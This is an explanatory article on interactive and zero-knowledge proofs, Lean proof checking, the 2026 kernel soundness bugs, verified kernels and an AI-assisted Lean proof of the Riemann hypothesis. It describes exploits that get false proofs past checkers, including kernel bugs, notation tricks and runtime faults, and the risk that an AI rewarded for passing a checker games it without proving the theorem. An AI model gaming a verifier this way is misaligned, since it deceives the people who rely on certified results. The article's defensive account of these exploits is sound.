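In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones until one of them has connected two opposite sides. A typical PSPACE question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on a very large board. A computer can try every line of play and reuse the same memory for each, so it needs little memory but an astronomical amount of time. A full winning strategy can't serve as a certificate, because it needs a reply to everything the opponent might do and would be far too long to read. But since IP = PSPACE,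 a powerful prover can convince a verifier, in a conversation of manageable length, that the player can force a win, even though the verifier might still not know what to play.

The theorem also limits what a verifier can confirm in this way to problems in PSPACE, however clever the prover is. This is because a computer with moderate memory could go through all the possible conversations one at a time and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

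A verifier can probably confirm more claims with two provers than with one, as long as it can question them separately, like a detective with two suspects. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed in 1990 that such a verifier can confirm exactly the claims in a class called NEXP, including claims whose ordinary certificates are exponentially long. A claim described in a hundred symbols might have a certificate of 2^100 symbols, which no computer could store. Fortnow considers the result strong evidence that two provers are more useful than one, but not a proof, because that conclusion depends on the unproven belief that NEXP and PSPACE are different.

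The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proved in 1992, limits how much of a proof the verifier has to read. For any claim in NP, a prover can rewrite an ordinary certificate in a special format that is only polynomially longer. The verifier then reads a few symbols at randomly chosen places, and the number it reads does not grow with the length of the proof. The verifier always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, it rejects whatever the prover has written at least half the time, so 20 separate tests bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million.

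An ordinary proof can go wrong in a single line, so someone who reads three random lines out of a million will almost certainly miss the mistake. The special format spreads any mistake over the whole text. The sum-check protocol does this in much the same way, since two different straight lines agree at no more than one point. A formal proof is a certificate, so the theorem applies to it as well. In principle, someone could become practically sure that a billion-step proof exists after reading a few dozen symbols of its rewritten form. They would understand the result being proved no better than before, and perhaps less well than someone who had read the first page of the original proof.

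### Zero-knowledge proofs

An ordinary certificate reveals more than the fact it certifies. For example, someone who proves that 8051 is not prime by showing that 83 divides it also reveals a factor. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a prover could convince a verifier of a claim without revealing anything else. They found such proofs for two problems in number theory and called them zero-knowledge proofs.

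Suppose two large graphs have the same structure, and the prover knows how to rename the points of one to get the other but wants to keep the renaming secret. The prover renames the points of the first graph at random and sends the verifier the resulting third graph. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two original graphs, then asks how to rename its points to get the third. An honest prover can always answer. If the original graphs differ in structure, the third can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time. The chance that a cheating prover passes 20 rounds is again less than one in a million.

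The verifier has learned nothing else if anything they can efficiently work out after the conversation, they could have worked out just from being told that the claim is true. In this example, the verifier could have written the whole record of the conversation alone. They would toss the coin first, shuffle the points of whichever graph it picks, and then write down the new graph, the question and the answer in the usual order. This forged record looks exactly like a real one, and the verifier can make it without knowing the secret, so a real record cannot contain any information about the secret.

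The verifier is convinced because the prover had to send the new graph before seeing the coin. Someone who reads the record afterwards cannot tell whether that happened, so the record gives them no reason to believe the claim. The verifier therefore cannot convince others by sharing the record, as they could by sharing an ordinary proof.

The definition also has to cover a verifier who breaks the rules. In the earlier test for graphs that differ, a dishonest verifier could send a graph from somewhere else and learn from the prover which of the two it matched. Goldreich and colleagues therefore say the test is probably not zero-knowledge, and they give a safer version.

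They also proved that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. Suppose the prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, the prover swaps the three colours at random and seals each country's colour in its own envelope. The verifier picks two neighbours at random and opens their envelopes. The verifier sees two different colours but, because of the swap, learns nothing about the colouring as a whole. If no proper colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must match (or have something other than a colour in an envelope). On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a one in a hundred chance of finding such a pair in each round, so after 1,400 rounds a cheating prover has less than one chance in a million of escaping detection. Encryption takes the place of the envelopes.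 Every NP question, including whether a theorem has a formal proof of a given length, can be turned into a question about colouring a network in this way.

A mathematician could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a rival that a theorem is true without revealing any of the argument. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes such a proof as highly convincing but not absolutely certain evidence that the theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof. The rival verifies the theorem without gaining any insight into it. In this case, the rival lacks understanding because the prover keeps the argument secret, and the argument itself might fit on a page. But zero-knowledge proofs do show that a claim can be verified without understanding why it is true.

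### What the methods require

These methods work only if the claim is stated precisely. The prover and the verifier must start from the same two graphs, the same polynomial or the same formal statement. If a chemist draws two molecules as graphs and leaves out a bond, the test will still correctly report whether the graphs differ, but that answer may be wrong for the molecules. Gasarch worries about the same problem when people translate theorems into Lean. A question like "is this a good law?" has no agreed translation into a graph or a polynomial.

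In interactive proofs, the prover must also be unable to predict the verifier's challenges. In the sum-check example, a prover who knew that the first challenge would be 3 could make the false claim that the total is 11, send 3X + 4, and pass every time. Similarly, the PCP theorem requires the prover to fix the whole proof before learning which symbols the verifier will read.

Engineers often want a proof that anyone can check later without exchanging messages with the prover. They can get one by calculating the challenges from the prover's own messages, using a scrambling function whose output is hard to predict. But a prover with enough computing power could try different messages until one produced a convenient challenge. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish proofs that no prover can fake from "arguments", which are only infeasible to fake. This distinction matters more when the prover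 may be far more capable than the verifier expected.

Finally, a prover must be able to produce the proof. It needs either more computing power than the verifier or extra information, such as the secret renaming of the graph. The theorem that IP = PSPACE assumes that the prover has all the power it needs, and in Shamir's protocol the prover may take exponentially longer than computing the answer would. Later protocols need much less computation. MIT describes one by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, for calculations that can be split into many parts and done at the same time. Its prover does only polynomially more work than the original calculation, and its verifier does little more than read the input.

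Even when answers are easy to check, they still have to be found. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open mathematics problems, but these were under 10% of the problems it had given the system, according to Computational Complexity.

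## How does a computer certify a proof that nobody has read?

People can rely on a formal proof without reading it because a proof assistant checks every step. AI systems mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a shared library for Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

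Thomas Hales led the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, which has half a million lines and took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Reading that proof at one line every ten seconds would take about 18 years of full-time work.

### How Lean checks a proof

In many programming languages, every value has a type. The number 5 is a natural number and "Tuesday" is a piece of text, and a program that tries to multiply them gets an error. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. A false statement is a type that has no terms. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence, and *Lean 4 Project* describes how the logician Per Martin-Löf built a system on it. Because of this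 correspondence, checking a proof amounts to checking that an expression has the right type, which computers do well.

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem divides : ∃ k : Nat, 83 * k = 8051 := ⟨97, rfl⟩
```

The text before the sign `:=` is the statement that 83 times some natural number k is 8051. The text after it is the proof, which consists of the number 97 and `rfl`. The term `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", stands for the claim that both sides of the equation come to the same value when k is 97. The kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, multiplies 83 by 97, gets 8051 and accepts the proof. With 98 in place of 97, it would get 8134 and reject the proof.

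Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single calculation settles them. In a set of slides, de Moura uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. One way to write it, with a proof, is:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, 2 * k + 1 = n

theorem isOdd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) :=
  fun ⟨k, h⟩ => ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [← h]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines "odd": n is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k. (`Prop` is Lean's name for the type of statements.) The theorem has the form "if A, then B", and in Lean a proof of such a statement is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. This function takes a number k and a proof h that 2k + 1 = n. It returns the number 2k² + 2k and a proof that n² is twice that number plus one. For example, if n is 7, then k is 3, and the function returns 24 and a proof that 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

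The words `rw` and `ring` call tactics, which are small programs that write part of the proof. Here `rw` replaces n with 2k + 1 and `ring` does the algebra. The tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks the term they produce. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person, a tactic or an AI wrote the rest of the proof.

The kernel's rules are mostly simple. For example, if f is a function from type A to type B, and a is a term of type A, then f applied to a is a term of type B. In logical terms, if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. The kernel uses the same rules even when a proof has millions of lines.

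Besides the rules, Lean has three standard axioms, which proofs may use without justifying them:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians decide to treat certain things as the same, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, Lean can make them equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one term, a proof can pick one without specifying which.

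Mathematicians use all three ideas routinely. Anyone can also declare a new axiom, including one that assumes the theorem they want to prove. Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which fills any gap in a proof so that its author can come back to it later. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the list contains anything but the standard three, the proof is unfinished or depends on an extra assumption.

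### Buzzard's four questions

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years getting colleagues to use Lean, explains what such code establishes in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

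Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, which looks right. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, just as "5 is even" is a well-formed sentence.

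This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the computer then accepts the proof, as happened in the early system with a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied.

An experienced Lean user would catch the zero in seconds, but some statements depend on many definitions. Buzzard describes an attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, which needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond what is already in Mathlib. If one definition in those lines is wrong, the statement may be about something other than the Hodge conjecture.

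Buzzard also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The list has several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the theorem. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of a library written by AI, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

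That is real evidence, but it covers only some mistakes. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. But if the definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the problem.

Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from section 5, though Buzzard still considers that corollary impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved everything in the papers, but a reader who assumed that a computer had checked the main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight.

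Compiling the code means running Lean on it, so that the kernel checks each proof. Very long proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

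Code can also compile without proving the statement it appears to prove. Lean lets users define their own notation, so an attacker could change what a symbol means and then prove something trivial that looks like a familiar theorem. A tool called comparator guards against this. De Moura gives a small example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that asks for a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`, with `sorry` as a placeholder for each. The prover sends back a file with 38 as the number and a short proof. Comparator then confirms that the statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

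The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that may be "malicious", and it puts unreviewed AI proofs in that category. This is a precaution, because an AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs past a checker might find a way to do so without proving the theorem.

### The readable version may be a different proof

AI companies often publish a paper in ordinary mathematical English alongside the Lean code. Such a paper can be wrong even if Lean accepts the code, as *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows.

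They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead produced a correct proof using the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong.

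The same thing can happen inside a major result. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function by using derivatives of another function, and it needs four more derivatives of the second function than it controls of the first. The closest Lean theorem adds up a different infinite series and so needs five, which makes it weaker than the lemma. The Lean version of another estimate in the paper has a different bound and a different argument.

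Bastounis and colleagues argue that the lemmas and arguments in OpenAI's paper still need ordinary peer review. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean code can show the theorem itself to be true. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, likewise find that many papers in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

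These differences matter mainly to people who want to understand the theorem, rather than just know whether it is true. The formal proof is too long for them to read, and the paper they can read may give a different argument, which nobody has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, so a specialist can still compare a particular theorem with its Lean version.

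### The kernel bugs of 2026

All of this assumes that the kernel works. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, true or false, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

Until 2026, people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean. On 22 July that year, the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps the two apart, so the bug did not affect it.

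Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception, including Kumar, whose proof exploited a fault in the kernel.

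de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it worked. Lean users can define new types by listing the ways to build their members. A family tree, for instance, might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Such a definition is "nested", because trees appear inside a list, and the kernel first rewrites it without the nesting. If the definition had a parameter that none of the building rules used, the rewriting dropped that parameter before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could put a nonsensical expression there and go on to prove anything. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan boiled Kumar's proof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

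The proof had also passed a check by nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same fault, but the week-old version used for the check had a different one, which made it wrongly accept the nonsensical expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Someone else had reported nanoda's fault, and Bailey's project had a fix for it, about a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the earlier report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both faults came to light at once because AI models had just become good enough to find them.

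Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI that specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel, and it found several more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes from 10 August, lists five of that version's kernel fixes as repairs to soundness problems. Only two of the five problems, including the one Kumar had used, could get a false proof past comparator when comparator ran Lean's kernel alone.

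On 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, on a wider search for such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that adversarial testing with AI found three soundness issues, which the developers fixed for the September release.

One of the August bugs, number 14807 in the Lean Language Reference, shows how a small oversight can make the whole system unreliable. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Suppose one person proves that a number less than 10 exists by giving 3, and another proves it by giving 7. Their proofs are equal, so if anyone could extract the number from a proof, it would follow that 3 = 7. The kernel has a check that forbids this, but it failed to apply the check to a certain kind of malformed expression. As a result, both the kernel and Nanoda accepted a proof of a contradiction.

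AI was very good at finding faults in the kernel when people asked it to, but that doesn't show that an AI would exploit one on its own to avoid the work of proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he had seen no case of this by December, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made it look as if the AI had been sneaky.

### Independent and verified kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the trouble comes from Lean's design, because its kernel does too much. Systems like HOL Light start from a few basic principles and construct everything else from them, including the kind of self-referring types that Kumar's proof exploited. The construction is tedious, but mistakes in it stay outside the kernel and can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness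 bugs too.

Paulson is also unimpressed by Lean's practice of storing whole proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He knew of no case of an independent checker catching a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found. That partly answers Paulson, though people had gone looking for those mistakes and nobody had been using them to pass off a false theorem. Bug 14807, which got past both kernels, supports Paulson. Two programs by different people can still miss the same error, particularly if they follow the same design.

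The Lean developers responded by adding more kernels and proving that some of them work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the main new kernel, con-leche. Claude wrote the kernel and a proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision.

The consistency proof translates Lean into set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and each term of that type becomes a member of the set. A contradiction is a type with no terms, so it becomes the empty set. The proof shows that this translation works for all code that con-leche accepts. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would be a member of the empty set, which has no members. Kumar's trick therefore can't work against con-leche, and neither can any other trick that relies on a programming mistake in the checking algorithm. The kernel is also fast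 enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The compiler, the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, could still have a fault. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two kernels rely on different compilers, so one compiler fault is unlikely to make both accept an invalid proof.

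A single command now checks a proof with five kernels: Lean's own, nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and lean4lean. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura warns that the current tools for running outside kernels will not be able to handle the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

### What people still have to trust

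Even after all five kernels accept a proof, its users are relying on several things that the kernels did not check:

- The formal statement has to mean what people think it means. This includes every definition behind it.
- Set theory has to be consistent. Con-leche's proof assumes this, and a theorem of Kurt Gödel's rules out a proof that assumes nothing: no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that a type theory closely related to Lean's and set theory can each be translated into the other, if set theory has some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore probably be a disaster for ordinary mathematics as well.
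- The compiler and runtime, the software that makes Lean run, have to work. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), security researchers used a fault in how Lean cuts up pieces of text to make a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem appear with Lean's blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault. Similarly, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a compression program that came with a proof of correctness and found a memory error in the runtime underneath it.
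- The hardware has to calculate correctly. A faulty chip or a stray electrical disturbance could turn a "no" into a "yes", but it would be very unlikely to do so again on a different machine.

People trust a proof because a kernel accepted it, and they trust con-leche because of another proof, which Lean's official kernel checked. That kernel had several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. This looks like an infinite regress, in which every checker needs another checker and nobody has verified anything.

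The regress rules out absolute certainty, but people have never had that for human proofs either. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians, who can't personally check every result they use, rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Those authors and referees also make mistakes, and no one has proved that their reasoning is consistent. A checking process should be judged by how likely it is to let a false theorem through, and adding another checker can greatly reduce that likelihood. If two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in ten thousand, and their faults were unrelated, both would accept only about one in a hundred million.

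That calculation works for honest mistakes. It fails if a capable AI is searching for a proof that every kernel wrongly accepts, because the faulty proofs it submits would not be random. Kumar's proof got past two kernels with unrelated faults because it was built to exploit both. So the regress is a more serious objection when the prover is much better at finding bugs than the people who maintain the kernels. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Kumar's did not survive for long, and anyone who examined it, including Claude, could see that it relied on a cheat.

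The verified kernels make such an attack much harder. An attacker would need to beat both con-leche and con-ron through faults in two different compilers or runtimes, or find a contradiction in set theory, which mathematicians have failed to do in more than a century. Defenders can also use AI to look for faults, and once they fix one, they can recheck every old proof.

Checking a proof with more kernels, however, does not show that the formal statement is the one people meant. An AI can help compare the two, but somebody has to know what the theorem was supposed to be about. Comparing them is usually much less work than reading the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, it means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, which a few specialists could do in weeks.

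## What happened when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code?

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

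### The hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Mathematicians can use this pattern to estimate how many primes there are up to any number. Up to a trillion, the estimate is 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, an error of 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get. In one exact version, the error for every x from 2,657 on is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), which is about 1.1 million at a trillion.

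Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis differently in 1859, using the zeta function, which adds up 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. At s = 2 the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had found that multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for every prime p gives the same total, so the function contains information about all the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line. The first one above the horizontal axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

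Before 2026, computers had checked more than ten trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line, but that left infinitely many unchecked. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had also proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". The proof made them all theorems at once, and people can use them without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

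Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these functions to study primes in particular sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

### Alpöge's account

Alpöge is a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). His archive has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines (Fukui 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written by hand (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take about 24 years of full-time work.

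Alpöge described how the work went in a four-page note that came with the code. He had been trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting, and he guided the search to the right counterpart of that setting for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

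The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3, because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, even counting repeats. So if it is zero 20 times over at every solution, there are at most 50 solutions, and more repetition would lower that limit.

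Stepanov's method gives a short proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace the whole numbers. The original was harder because whole numbers have no derivatives, so it is unclear what "zero many times over" should mean for them. Alpöge and Claude got a similar effect from a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which acts like one more repetition of the zero. Claude proposed using about √X lifts to control the primes up to X. Alpöge chose this as the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

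Much of the proof concerns automorphic forms on large groups, a subject Alpöge said he knew little about. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. Claude had also put together his note's timeline, which starts on 6 October.

This account of who did what comes from one person, who works for the company that sells Claude. But he gains nothing obvious by admitting he could not explain his own theorem, and the admission fits his decision to release only code.

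The note is also the source of a much-repeated page count. Alpöge wrote that he had not released a written proof because it would have been huge and unreadable. He added in a footnote that he had generated one anyway for his own amusement, and that it exceeded 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began by stating that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. The Register, in an article that McBurnett links to, then reported that the written proof was 250,000 pages of slop. The certification does not depend on that document, which is separate from the Lean code. The code would fill about 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

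### The checks

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT who edits a journal in the field, began checking the code on the day it came out. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results for 20 November:

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | about 18:17 | No rejections |
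| nanoda, on the whole proof | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, on the whole proof | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | about 21:55 | Five files hit a step limit, then passed with a higher one |

The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It takes up 61.6 gigabytes in the form that outside kernels read. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check it because they did not yet support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche.

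By 21 November Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had independently compiled the code and run it through Lean's kernel and nanoda. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks using Claude, which had helped write the proof, but the kernels determined the results, and anyone can run the same programs without Claude.

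The Lean community blog published the communities' certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on 21 November at 13:55. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through Buzzard's four questions. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the intended statement, and Lean's official kernel and con-ron had accepted the proof, as other programs had earlier.

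The formal statement was in Mathlib years before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to make the proof easier. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The exception for s = 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Mathlib's definition produces one that nobody chose. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false even if the actual Riemann hypothesis were true. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement leaves out s = 1 altogether.

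Sutherland also used an equivalence due to Jeffrey Lagarias to connect the theorem to a claim that doesn't mention the zeta function. For a whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the divisors of n add up to no more than H + e^H × ln H. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the limit is about 12.83. Others had already formalized this equivalence in Lean, and their proof would probably have failed if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were subtly wrong.

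A critic named Nielsen argued that the proof was empty. One step requires a geometric condition, and Nielsen found that the code defines it as `True`, a statement that always holds. Nielsen concluded that the code proved only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. Schiller responded in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), which describes rebuilding the archive over 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The final theorem does depend on the trivial condition, as Nielsen had said.

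But that does not make the proof invalid. If someone proves that 5 = 2 + 3 and remarks along the way that 2 = 2, the remark adds nothing and does no harm. An unproved assumption would be a problem, but the final theorem has none. Schiller traced the condition through the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items behind the result, and found that the code passes it along without detectably using its content. It is unclear why the condition is there. Nielsen expected a step labelled "geometry" to contain some geometry, as a reader of an ordinary proof would. But a machine-written proof may be correct even if the names of its steps mislead human readers.

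### How the proof works

Baiying Liu, a mathematician at Purdue University, has since written the argument out in ordinary mathematical language, and people can follow it in outline. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) starts with a sum over primes, shows that a bound on the sum rules out any zeros in the wrong place, and then gets the bound from a long chain of theta lifts.

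**The sum over primes.** Number theorists give each power of a prime p the weight ln p, and every other number the weight zero. So 7 has weight ln 7, 8 has weight ln 2 because it is 2³, and 6 has weight zero. In the simplest version of the sum, we multiply the weight of each number n up to x by 1/n − 1/x and add the results. The total should be close to ln x − 1.577. For x = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and the total is 0.911. The expected value is 0.725, which leaves a remainder of 0.186.

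Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this remainder as x grows. If the zero has real part 1/2, the height of its wave shrinks in proportion to 1/√x. If it had real part 3/4, the height would shrink only in proportion to 1/x^(1/4). When x is a trillion, 1/√x is one millionth and 1/x^(1/4) is one thousandth, so the second wave would be far too tall.

To rule out the zero at 3/4, it is therefore enough to show that the remainder never rises much above 1/√x. A lower bound isn't needed, because a wave that swings far down also swings far up. Riemann had already shown that zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so if no zeros have real part above 1/2, none have real part below it.

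Liu's actual sum also includes an auxiliary prime d, which brings in the zeros of other functions. The waves from those zeros could cancel the wave that matters. Liu avoids this by choosing d so that those functions have no zeros in the relevant region.

Almost all the work goes into proving that the remainder stays below the limit. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. To prove the bound for each large x, the proof uses a chain of m lifts, where m is the smallest power of two that is at least √x. If x is a million, the chain has 1,024 lifts.

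Liu applies the chain to a whole family of automorphic forms and calculates a determinant, which measures the volume that the resulting forms span. The proof then estimates the logarithm of this volume in two ways. Write R for the remainder, A for a large quantity that appears in both estimates, and E for the errors. Leaving out many details and putting everything on the same scale, the estimates are:

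- The logarithm is at most A − mR + E.
- The logarithm is at least A − E.

Together these give mR ≤ 2E, so R ≤ 2E/m. Since m is about √x and Liu can keep E below any power of x, however small, R is at most slightly larger than 1/√x, which is the bound the proof requires.

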